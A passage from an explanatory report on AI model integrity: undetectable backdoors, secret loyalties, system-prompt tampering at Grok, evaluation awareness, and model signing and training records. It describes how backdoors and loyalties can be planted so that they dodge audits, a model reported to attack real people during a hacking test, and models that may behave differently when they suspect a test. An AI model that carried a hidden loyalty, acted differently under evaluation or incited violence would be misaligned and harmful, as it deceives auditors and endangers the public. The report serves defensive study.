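The altered classifier contains the public key, which it needs to check signatures. The company keeps the secret key. When a paying customer would be rejected, the company signs the main part of the application and writes the signature into the last digits. The application looks almost the same, but the classifier now approves it.

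Testing provably can't expose this backdoor. Suppose somebody without the secret key has an efficient method of finding an application on which h̃ and h disagree. By the definition above, they can disagree only if s is a valid signature of m, so the method can forge signatures. If the signature scheme is secure, no such method exists.

If one random string in 2¹²⁸ is a valid signature, a tester who tried a billion applications a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of finding one. The altered classifier will also be as accurate as the unaltered one on any ordinary test, because the two give the same answers there.

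Comparing the model with the original classifier does not help either if the tester can only submit applications and read the answers. A collection of applications from paying customers would not help the tester alter a new one, because each signature fits only the application it was made for. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. Those applications would prove that the backdoor exists, but the bank would first need a reason to suspect the customers who submitted them.

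The theorem depends on three conditions. Secure digital signatures must exist, which most cryptographers believe and which software updates and online payments already rely on. The tester must have limited computing power, because someone with unlimited power could forge any signature. The tester also must not look inside the classifier. In practice, the input needs enough unimportant digits to hold a signature, which is easy in a photograph but would be difficult in a short loan form.

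Unlike a fuzzy trigger, this one works only if every digit of the signature is correct, so a scanner that tries fragments of the trigger would not set off the backdoor.

### When the inspector can see the weights

The signature theorem doesn't guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden from an operator who downloads the model and inspects it. The operator might recognise the part that checks signatures, or find it by comparing the weights with a clean copy. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore proved a separate result for inspectors who see everything, but it covers only certain kinds of model.

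The main one is random Fourier features, a method from 2007. The program draws a large set of random numbers and uses them to turn each input into a list of wave-like features. It then learns how much weight to give each feature. The attacker follows this procedure on the customer's training data and tampers only with the random numbers. They look random to everyone else but contain a hidden pattern that lets the attacker change the classifier's answer with a small change to the input.

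An inspector may examine the weights, the training data and even the random numbers. To tell tampered random numbers from honest ones, the inspector would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar proof for a simple neural network with one hidden layer, based on a different problem that researchers also believe is hard.

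From these results they conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions, and that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted source must assume the risk. This is sensible advice for the bank, but the conclusion is broader than what they proved. The result for inspectors who see the weights applies to two simple kinds of model, not to the much deeper networks behind today's language models. It shows that no scanner can work for every model, but not how well one might work for a particular kind.

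The theorem also has little bearing on the backdoors that researchers have planted in language models so far. Those come from poisoned examples or edited neurons, and nobody designed them to be as hard to find as a digital signature is to forge. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would usually fail their definition of undetectable, since statistical methods can find traces of the poison. The theorem therefore does not rule out scanners that catch such backdoors.

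Engineers would like to guarantee that small changes to an input never change a classifier's answer, a property called robustness. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in a robust classifier, no efficient test can distinguish the original from the backdoored version, in which a small change to any input can reverse the answer. Efficient tests of the finished model alone would therefore not be enough to certify that it is robust.

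### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. The signature in the loan application is in the last digits, so the bank could add a small random amount to every number before running the classifier. The noise would spoil the signature and leave most decisions on honest applications unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed such a defence and showed that it works if the bank knows how large the attacker's changes can be.

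That condition is hard to meet. Noise of a few pounds will destroy a signature hidden in the pennies, but an attacker who knows about the noise can hide the signature in the hundreds instead. The bank then has to add noise of several hundred pounds, which makes its decisions on small loans unreliable. In the worst case, enough noise to disable the backdoor would also make the classifier useless.

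Text has no exact equivalent of small random noise. An operator could have another program paraphrase every request, which would probably destroy a trigger made of odd characters. But a paraphrased request to repair a file in the Linux kernel is still about the Linux kernel, so it would presumably still trigger AISLE's backdoor.

A defender can also train the model a little more on clean data to try to disturb the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature backdoor can be built to withstand such training. Learned backdoors are less robust, as Souly and colleagues found when they weakened the German one, but it can be hard to tell whether one is gone. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports that after further fine-tuning an agent may stop carrying out the attack but still recognise the trigger. An operator who counted only successful attacks would think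 the backdoor was gone.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a harmless backdoor in the suspect model and using what it shares internally with the unknown backdoor to remove both. Researchers working on a similar defence found that known and unknown backdoors produce similar activity inside a model, so training the model to ignore the known trigger can also weaken its response to the hidden one. The approach depends on the two backdoors being alike, and an attacker who knew of the defence would try to make the hidden one different.

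Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion weights while the models were running. They used steering, which adds a fixed push to a model's internal activity. A push based on six questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents worked no better than a push in a random direction. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without damaging them. A push based on the trigger itself did better, but an operator who already knew the trigger would have little need for it. The researchers also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so an operator who disabled a backdoor this way might not notice that the model had been damaged.

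The bank could instead prevent the tampering by requiring proof of how the company trained the classifier. Cryptographic methods let one computer prove to another that it carried out a calculation correctly, and checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the calculation. Because the attacker in the random-features result tampers only with random numbers, the bank would have to supply these itself or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training alone. The bank and the company would also have to agree on the training procedure in advance, which is not realistic if the bank hired the company for its expertise. Somebody who downloads a finished model can use this method only if the developer produced such a proof when training it. Even then, the proof would show only that the training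 ran as described, not that the data was free of poison.

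## Models secretly changed to favour a person or cause

A company can change how its chatbot behaves without retraining the model. Before every conversation, the model receives a system prompt, which contains instructions that users don't normally see. Anyone who can edit this text can change the chatbot's answers to all its users at once, and checking the model's weights against their reference hash won't reveal the change.

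### Grok's altered instructions

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok spent several hours bringing up the discredited claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X, Elon Musk's social network. A baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Newsday reports that other users had asked about video games or a streaming service's change of name. It also notes that Musk has expressed views on X similar to those in Grok's replies.

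xAI said that an employee had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3.15 that morning. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the company's statement, which IT-Online quotes. The employee had got around xAI's review process, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports.

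Users noticed the change because it affected answers on every subject. If the claim had appeared only in Grok's answers about South African farmers, most readers would probably have taken it for the model's usual answer, and the instruction might have stayed in place much longer.

xAI had given a similar explanation in February, after somebody instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, as The Star (2025) recalls. The company's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee, according to Fortune (2025). In both cases, the only evidence that the change was unauthorised is xAI's own account, and a company has an obvious reason to disown a change that embarrasses it.

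After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, promised stricter reviews and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. But users can rely on a published prompt only if it is the one in use. In July, Grok repeated antisemitic tropes, and xAI partly blamed an instruction not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this text appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts, which xAI was updating by hand.

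Outsiders also couldn't tell which answers the May change had affected. Around the same time, Grok had questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and when The Decoder (2025) reported this, xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

In July 2025 a new version, Grok 4, was found to look up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from information the model had about its own origins. That is plausible, because Musk owns xAI and the model might have treated his opinions as the company's position when users asked for its own. But whether or not anyone at xAI planned this, someone who read only the answer would not have known that Musk's views had shaped it.

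### Whether an approved change can breach integrity

An owner could also secretly approve such behaviour. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and reduced the exhaust gases only during the test. A regulator who compared a car's software with the manufacturer's copy would have found them identical, because the manufacturer had installed the cheat. Banerjee and Aarne mention the fraud as a warning about AI companies whose executives have too much unchecked power.

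Under most definitions of integrity in NIST's glossary, data loses its integrity only when someone changes it without authorisation. By that standard, a model keeps its integrity if a chief executive orders a hidden bias through the proper channels. Banerjee and Aarne would count that bias as a breach, because they define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a model's behaviour. They include executives among the insiders who might tamper with a model, since senior leaders can often override security controls and influence internal reviews.

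The word "secret" is also a problem, because AI companies keep most details of their training confidential, and few users would call a model compromised just because its maker did not announce every adjustment. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, use a narrower definition, in which a model has a secret loyalty if somebody has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without telling its operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a government, a company or one of the company's executives. If the company states the bias in its published rules, the loyalty is overt, and customers and regulators can object to it.

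| Case | Unauthorised change? | Secret or unauthorised change? | Secret loyalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody tells Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Trump | Yes, by xAI's account | Yes | Yes, if the aim was to serve them |
| Somebody tells Grok to bring up South Africa | Yes, by xAI's account | Yes | Doubtful, because it promoted a claim and not clearly an actor |
| Grok 4 looks up Musk's views | No | No, if nobody planned it | No, if nobody planned it |
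| An owner approves a bias in its own favour and hides it | No | Yes | Yes |
| An owner approves the same bias and publishes it | No | No | No |

Whether the owner's hidden bias is unauthorised depends on whose permission counts. A ministry that uses a chatbot to draft briefings has agreed to use an assistant, but not one that quietly favours its maker. The permission of the operator, here the ministry, seems the better standard, since the operator acts on the answers. Even by this standard, Grok 4's searches do not count as an unauthorised change, because nobody is known to have changed anything to cause them.

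### How a loyalty differs from a backdoor

In an ordinary backdoor, such as the one in AISLE's kernel-repair models, the attacker chooses both the trigger and the response in advance. A secret loyalty has a beneficiary, and it can leave more of the decisions to the model. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes how loyalties vary in when the model acts and what it does. The timing can depend on anything from a fixed trigger to the model's own assessment of every situation, and the response can range from a single planned action to anything the model predicts would help the beneficiary.

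Scanners that search for a fixed trigger or response are poorly suited to finding a loyalty that has neither. However, while a trigger can be almost any string of characters, only a limited number of governments, companies and individuals are able and willing to tamper with a major model. Kwon and colleagues think this gives defenders an advantage, because they can test for loyalty to the most likely beneficiaries.

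### Training a model to favour one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could detect a narrow loyalty trained into a model. They fine-tuned three versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, on about 60,000 artificial conversations. The models learned to encourage users with extreme views to commit acts such as violence or sabotage if these would benefit one particular politician, whom the paper does not name, but were supposed to behave normally with everyone else.

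Each model showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of 200 test conversations that met the conditions. The rate was at most 2.5 per cent with users who supported the same politician but had no extreme intentions, and at most 1 per cent with extreme supporters of other politicians.

To check that the training had not changed ordinary conversations, Lamerton and Roger compared the models' predictions with those of the originals. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single token is

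KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the original model's probability for each possible next token, q is the trained model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the predictions are identical. The averages were between 0.002 and 0.004. A value of 0.004 is roughly what results if one of two equally likely words drops from 50 to 45.5 per cent, which nobody would notice in a chat.

### What the auditors found

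All the audits were black-box, meaning that the auditor could give the model text and read its output but could not look inside. Lamerton and Roger used five kinds of scripted test:

- asking the model directly whom it serves;
- writing the beginning of its answer and letting it continue;
- doing the same with what looks like the model's private notes;
- leaving out the chat format, so that the model simply continues a text;
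- letting the model write both sides of a conversation.

The researchers repeated the tests at five levels of knowledge, from an auditor who knew only that models can have hidden objectives to one who knew who the politician was and what conditions triggered the loyalty. The table shows how many of the 150 answers at each level revealed the loyalty, after the researchers checked by hand the answers an AI judge had flagged.

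| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The conditions, but not the politician | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The politician, but not the conditions | 7 (4.7%) | 5 (3.3%) | 9 (6.0%) |
| Both | 7 (4.7%) | 20 (13.3%) | 25 (16.7%) |

Knowing the conditions did not help auditors at all without the politician's name, probably because the models refuse to help extremists who support anyone else. An auditor who guesses the wrong name therefore sees the model refuse, as it should.

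Lamerton and Roger call detection low even when the auditor knows which politician is involved, which is true of a single answer. But an auditor who ran all 150 tests on any of these models would have seen at least five revealing answers, while the untrained models gave none. Recognising those answers would be harder, because models under this kind of questioning often invent secret objectives. About a third of the answers that the AI judge flagged were false alarms, and the researchers could tell which were false because they knew exactly what they had planted.

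They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model. It could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from models without the loyalty training until it was told which politician and conditions were involved. Even then the results were confusing, because the loyal models encouraged extreme acts in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations, while the smallest model without the loyalty training did so in 70 per cent. A weak model may help an extremist simply because its safety training is poor.

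An auditor can address this problem by repeating the test with other names. When the researchers did this with the 7-billion-weight model, 18 per cent of answers showed loyalty to the real beneficiary, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for four other politicians. This method can still identify the wrong person. In a less selective model that the researchers trained for comparison, the loyalty spread to other politicians, mostly those who resembled the intended beneficiary.

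To test every combination of 100 plausible beneficiaries and 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each, an auditor would need 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search prohibitive, although a large AI company could probably afford one of this size. The search would fail if the list left out the condition under which the model favours its beneficiary.

### Reading the training data instead

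The loyalty was easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyal examples with ordinary conversations in different proportions and trained a model with 7 billion weights on each mixture. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then rated 100 randomly chosen conversations from each mixture on a five-point scale of concern.

| Share of poisoned examples | Poisoned examples among those with the highest rating | Loyal behaviour when the conditions were met |
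|---|---|---|
| 12.5 per cent | 5 of 7 | 61.5 per cent |
| 6.25 per cent | 3 of 5 | 64.5 per cent |
| 3.125 per cent | 1 of 3 | 55.5 per cent |

When the researchers kept the amount of poisoned training data roughly constant and added more ordinary text, the models' loyalty did not clearly weaken. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data.

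Lamerton and Roger are generous in calling the monitor precise even at low shares, where only one flag out of three was correct. The three samples together should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations, and the monitor gave its highest rating to nine of them. It gave the same rating to six of the roughly 278 ordinary ones. If those rates held for a million conversations, 1,000 of them poisoned, the monitor would flag about 400 poisoned and 22,000 ordinary conversations. A reviewer might still notice the same politician's name recurring.

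These examples openly encouraged violence. An attacker who wanted subtler favouritism could use less alarming examples, and Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that subliminal methods might evade a data monitor altogether. They did not test methods that examine a model's internal activity, which earlier researchers had used successfully on sleeper agents.

### Loyalties that nobody has built yet

A model with a broad loyalty would look for ways to help its beneficiary in any situation and decide when acting was worth the risk. It might write slightly weaker code for a rival country's army, or pass its loyalty on to the next model it helped to train. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a model. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in June 2026 that models did not yet have the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to scheme for an attacker, but might soon.

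Researchers disagree about how hard it would be to train a model to secretly favour a person or cause. Some expect it to be easy, because a language model has already learned what a large government or company wants and how a disloyal employee behaves, so the training only has to connect the two. The model that took on Hitler's character after training on 90 harmless facts supports this view. Others reply that playing a character is much easier than consistently pursuing somebody's interests in situations the training never covered.

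Lamerton and Roger's results support the sceptics, at least for small models. In the same setup, a backdoor with a fixed trigger sentence and a fixed reply worked every time after about 900 examples, while the narrow loyalty needed all 60,000 to work 70 per cent of the time. The loyalty was also less reliable in Petri's conversations, which differed more from the training data. The three models trained on diluted data showed it in only 3 of 60 such conversations, even though Petri had been given a description of what to look for. A determined attacker with better data and a more capable model might do better.

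### When a model suspects a test

All these audits assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

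This does not show that Mythos 5.2 has a hidden loyalty, or that it behaves better when it suspects a test. But it makes good behaviour in a test much weaker evidence. Suppose a model has a loyalty that would show in half of all tests, except that the model hides it whenever it suspects one. If it never suspected anything, its chance of passing 20 tests would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If it suspects a test 96 per cent of the time, each test has only a 2 per cent chance of catching it, and its chance of passing all 20 is

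0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The auditor would need nearly 700 tests to bring that back down to one in a million.

In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real.

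A model may suspect it is being tested without writing this down, which makes its suspicions harder for auditors to count, and this may become more common. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving a subject out of their written reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

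Anthropic also looks for such suspicions in the model's internal activity. It found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An auditor could give a model the same task with and without signs of a test and compare the results, but if the model suspects a test 96 per cent of the time, there are very few cases without suspicion to use in the comparison.

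## What hashes, signatures and training records prove

An auditor who receives only a finished model has to infer from its behaviour or weights whether somebody tampered with it. A developer can make this much easier by recording what went into the model and what was done to it. Hashes and signatures then reveal any tampering with the files after they were hashed or signed, but not earlier tampering.

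### The 2025 guidance

In May 2025 the NSA, the FBI, the US cyber-defence agency CISA and their Australian, New Zealand and British partners published joint advice on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is meant mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers these risks:

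- **Data supply chain.** Data that a third party collected may be wrong or poisoned before it arrives.
- **Maliciously modified data.** An attacker changes the data to influence what the model learns.
- **Data drift.** The data a model receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data, for example because somebody upstream has switched from miles to kilometres.

The agencies divide a system's life into six stages.

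| Stage | What the agencies ask for | Risks they list |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Security measures from the start, including a study of likely attacks | Supply chain |
| Collecting data | Checks on the data and its origin, limits on access, secure transfer | Supply chain, modified data |
| Building the model | Protection of the data and the training computers against tampering | Supply chain, modified data |
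| Testing | Security tests, including attempts to deceive the model, and a check that the data is intact | Supply chain, modified data |
| Deployment | Strict access controls and monitoring for odd behaviour | All three |
| Operation | Continuous risk assessment, regular audits and a plan for incidents | All three |

Drift can look like an attack. The agencies advise that a slow decline in a model's accuracy is more likely to be drift, and an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This rule would miss most of the poisoning that researchers have demonstrated, because a model with a backdoor does not get worse on ordinary inputs.

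Their suggestion to add more clean data, so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, also looks less promising now. Later that year, Souly and colleagues found that a hundred times as many clean examples hardly weakened a backdoor. More clean data may still help against misinformation.

### Voluntary advice and a binding rule

Following the agencies' advice is voluntary, even though they often write "must". The document sets no penalties and comes without any warranty.

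Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as programs that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or form part of certain medical devices. Providers must make these systems resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning (the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training). A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

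The article does not mention hashes, signatures or ledgers, so the voluntary advice is far more specific than the binding rule. The article also refers to unauthorised third parties, which does not clearly cover an owner who secretly approves a bias in their own favour.

The act originally set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On that timetable, Article 15 would not yet bind any provider.

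### From collected articles to a running model

Suppose a company collects a million medical articles, fine-tunes somebody else's open model on them and sells the result to hospitals as an assistant for doctors. If the company followed the agencies' advice and current proposals for signing models, it might keep these records.

| Step | What the company hashes | Who signs | Where the record is | What the company would notice |
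|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Each article, with its source and date | The employee or program that collected it | Internal ledger | A change to an article after collection |
| Cleaning | Each edited version, as a new entry | The person who made the edit | Internal ledger | An edit that nobody logged |
| Start of training | The full list of articles | The person who approved the list | Internal ledger | An article added, removed or replaced since approval |
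| End of training | Every file belonging to the model | The training program, in the company's name | Public log | A change to the model since training |
| Approval | The version that passed the tests | Two people | Release log | A release that nobody approved |
| Use | The model on the server | Nobody, because the server compares it with the approved hash | Server log | Another model in place of the approved one |
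| Answers | Usually nothing | Nobody | Nowhere | Nothing |

The company can approve the million-article dataset with one signature by hashing every article, putting the hashes in a list and signing the list.

The ledger should be append-only, meaning that people can add entries but not change old ones. A common way to enforce this is to include the previous hash in each new one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

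where H is the hash function. Anybody who alters entry 400 then has to recalculate every later hash. A person who controls the whole ledger can easily do so, and the company should therefore regularly give the latest hash to somebody outside. An outsider who kept last week's value would find that the recalculated ledger no longer contains it.

Just before training starts, the company checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the NSA and its partners advise the company to abort the training and audit the whole database.

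The company should discard any file that does not match the hash published by the dataset's makers, who provide hashes in some cases to guard against web addresses that change hands. Most web pages have no published hash, so the first record is the one the company makes when the data arrives. The agencies advise organisations not to use web-crawled data they cannot check properly. Makers of large language models can hardly follow this advice, because nobody can read billions of pages and few developers could do without those pages.

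The company in the example also inherits whatever is in the open model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) recommends checking a model's signature whenever somebody uploads it to a sharing site, chooses it for an application or uses it to build another model. The check would show that the file came from its stated developer, but would give no information about the data used to train it. To address that gap, the agencies suggest asking the developer to certify that the training data included nothing known to be compromised. An honest developer could still sign such a certificate for a poisoned model, because the poisoned data that matters is usually unknown.

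### Swapping the model before use

In a model swap, an attacker who can reach the servers replaces the approved model with a tampered one they have trained elsewhere. Banerjee points out that this gets around every defence that protects only the data. The ledger, the signatures and the test results would still be correct, but they would describe the approved model, which would no longer be answering the doctors' questions.

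Checking the server's model against the approved hash only when it loads is not enough, because an attacker may tamper with it afterwards. Even with a daily check at midnight, an attacker could install a tampered model at 1 a.m., restore the original at 11 p.m. and pass the checks on both nights.

Banerjee and Aarne want at least two people to authorise each new model, and an independent party to verify that the deployed version is the approved one. The log should record who approved it, which tests it passed and how it should behave. They also want safeguards for the programs that filter training data, since an attacker could swap a good filter for a bad one. A developer can test for this by planting samples that the good filter is known to catch and seeing whether they get through.

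Operators often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. This legitimate change gives the rounded copy a completely different hash, so each converted copy needs its own signed record, linked to the original's. Without that record, an operator can't tell from the hash whether somebody rounded the weights or replaced them.

### How developers sign models now

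A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing them together. The format lists every file with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list, so an attacker who changed only the settings would still invalidate the signature. A developer could presumably add the system prompt to the list, which would let a server detect a change like the one xAI reported for Grok.

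The format does not specify what kind of key the signer uses. It even allows certificates that signers issue to themselves, which anyone can create in any name. A signature backed by such a certificate is useful only to someone who has already confirmed by other means whose key it is.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends a signing method that doesn't require developers to guard keys for years. The training program proves its identity to a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for who holds a key, and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log. Anyone can check them after the certificate expires, because the log shows that the signing took place.

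If a rogue employee releases a model in the company's name, the log only makes the release visible, although it is also supposed to prevent it. Somebody at the company therefore still has to watch the log for unauthorised signatures.

HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the format, reported that the chipmaker NVIDIA was signing all the models it publishes in its catalogue, and that Google was testing signatures with the model-sharing site Kaggle. These signatures cover finished models. Google (2025) described signing datasets as a future goal, and Maruseac and colleagues still planned to add information about training data to the format.

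In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, Sharif notes that no system in production signs a model's individual answers. A hospital therefore cannot prove afterwards which version of a model gave a particular piece of advice. Sharif proposes an unbroken chain of signed records from the training data to each answer, but the draft is one person's proposal and not a standard.

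### Proving what a model learned from

A signed list of articles shows what a company says it trained on. The company could have used something else and signed the wrong list, by mistake or deliberately. Repeating the training of a large model to check the list would cost as much as the original run, and the two models would rarely match exactly even if the list were correct.

The mismatch comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the large number, it gets 1,000.4, which it rounds to 1,000, and the second 0.4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. Real computers keep more digits, but training involves a huge number of additions across many chips, and the order of those additions can vary. Each training step builds on the last, so the differences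 can grow.

An auditor who gets a different hash cannot tell whether tampering or rounding caused it. Accepting small differences between the weights would solve this, but it would also let an attacker hide small changes, as the error threshold in a power grid's control centre does.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got identical training results on three types of graphics processor. They calculated with more digits than necessary, rounded at fixed points and recorded which way the first computer had rounded in close cases. But the larger of their two models had 117 million weights, a small fraction of the number in leading models.

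The auditor could also check the training in sections, if the developer saved enough along the way. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing some or all of the weights, their adjustments, the random choices and the batch of data at every step, but expect this to need far too much storage. Take a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens in batches of 2 million. Training has 130,000 steps. If the developer stores four numbers per weight (the weight, its adjustment and two running averages that many training methods use) at 4 bytes each, one step takes

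13 billion × 4 × 4 bytes = 208 gigabytes

and the whole run takes about 27 million gigabytes. Saving only every thousandth step reduces this to about 27,000, which a large company could easily afford.

The auditor can then pick some of the 130 sections, start from the saved weights and repeat the calculation. If somebody added unrecorded data during only one section, an auditor who repeated ten sections at random would have a 10 in 130 chance, or about 8 per cent, of picking that section. For a 90 per cent chance, the auditor would have to repeat 117 of the 130 sections.

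*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a test that takes less computing. A model predicts text unusually well for a short time after training on it, so a saved version should do this for the latest batches the developer reported. If it doesn't, the developer probably trained on something else. The test can expose a false account of the training data, but it is presumably less useful for finding a few hundred extra documents among millions. Cryptographic proofs of training, which the bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example could demand, avoid the need for trust but take even more computing.

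### When a valid record misleads

**Data poisoned before signing.** If 250 of the company's million articles were already poisoned when it collected them, every later check would pass. Filtering before signing helps, but the filter has to be very good. By Banerjee and Aarne's reasoning, a filter that removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned text forces an attacker to supply a thousand times as much, or 250,000 documents. Few individuals could do that, but the Pravda network published about fourteen times that many articles in 2024. Crawlers collect only some of them.

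The records become useful once somebody has found the poison, because the company can look up which models trained on those articles. Banerjee suggests that a developer whose dataset is known to be complete and unaltered could also run all of it through the finished model and watch for bad behaviour. If the dataset contains the trigger, it should set off the backdoor. The test would be expensive, the developer would have to recognise the bad behaviour, and a backdoor that the model inferred from harmless facts might never appear.

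An employee with permission to sign can sign a tampered model, and so can malicious software on that employee's computer. A valid signature would then help the attacker by making customers less suspicious. Requiring two signatures forces an attacker to deceive or recruit two people, but a similar safeguard failed at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required three signatures, because all the signers saw the same false page. Requiring two signatures works better if the signers check the model on separate computers. Such rules also slow development, and Banerjee and Aarne expect companies to resist them unless they become easier to use.

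Someone who steals a signing key can sign anything in its owner's name, as Stuxnet's makers evidently did with Realtek's. Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave no long-term key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the account or program that requests certificates can request a new one. The false signature would appear in Sigstore's public log, where the impersonated company could find it, whereas signing with an ordinary stolen key may leave no record.

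**A compromised verifier.** The server in the example checks its own model, so an attacker who controls the server could run the tampered model and report the approved model's hash. Stuxnet similarly hid its additions from engineers who read back the controller's program. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want the hardware to enforce the check. Sigstore also lets users rely on the sharing site's check, but an attacker who compromises the site can then mark any file as verified.

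**Correctly recorded content can still be false.** A medical article can have a perfect record of its history and still recommend a dangerous dose, just as a badly calibrated thermometer can produce signed readings that are wrong. The NSA and its partners acknowledge that content credentials, which are signed labels recording the origin and edits of a picture or video, do not show whether the content is true.

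One proposed defense for web data is to trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This makes poisoning harder for an attacker with only a few pages, but it would do little against a network like Pravda, which repeats the same material on many sites.

### Weaknesses found in current cryptography

All signed records rest on the assumption that nobody can work out a secret key from the matching public key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name any algorithms or publish their methods.

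Three days earlier, the NSA (2026) had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that a British official confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The official also declined to name the algorithms.

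The public therefore does not know whether the weaknesses affect digital signatures. They might affect only methods for keeping messages secret, and this evidence does not show that any signature scheme is broken. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens a signature scheme called HAWK, but that is a separate finding and affects no system in production.

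If an attacker found a practical way to forge a type of signature, old records would be affected too. The attacker could sign a tampered model in the developer's name without stealing the signing key, and could backdate the signature. Nobody could tell a genuine old signature from a forged one unless other evidence showed that it existed before the method became known. A public log can provide that evidence if outsiders kept copies of it. Developers can also re-sign old records with a newer scheme while the old one is still sound. A flaw in a signature scheme would not necessarily affect hashes, which rely on the separate assumption that nobody can construct two files with the same hash.

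Many devices contain a built-in public key and accept any firmware (the software that runs the hardware) with a matching signature. The NSA warns that these keys may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and wants them to be a priority. The same problem probably affects the hardware checks that Banerjee and Aarne would like to use against model swaps.

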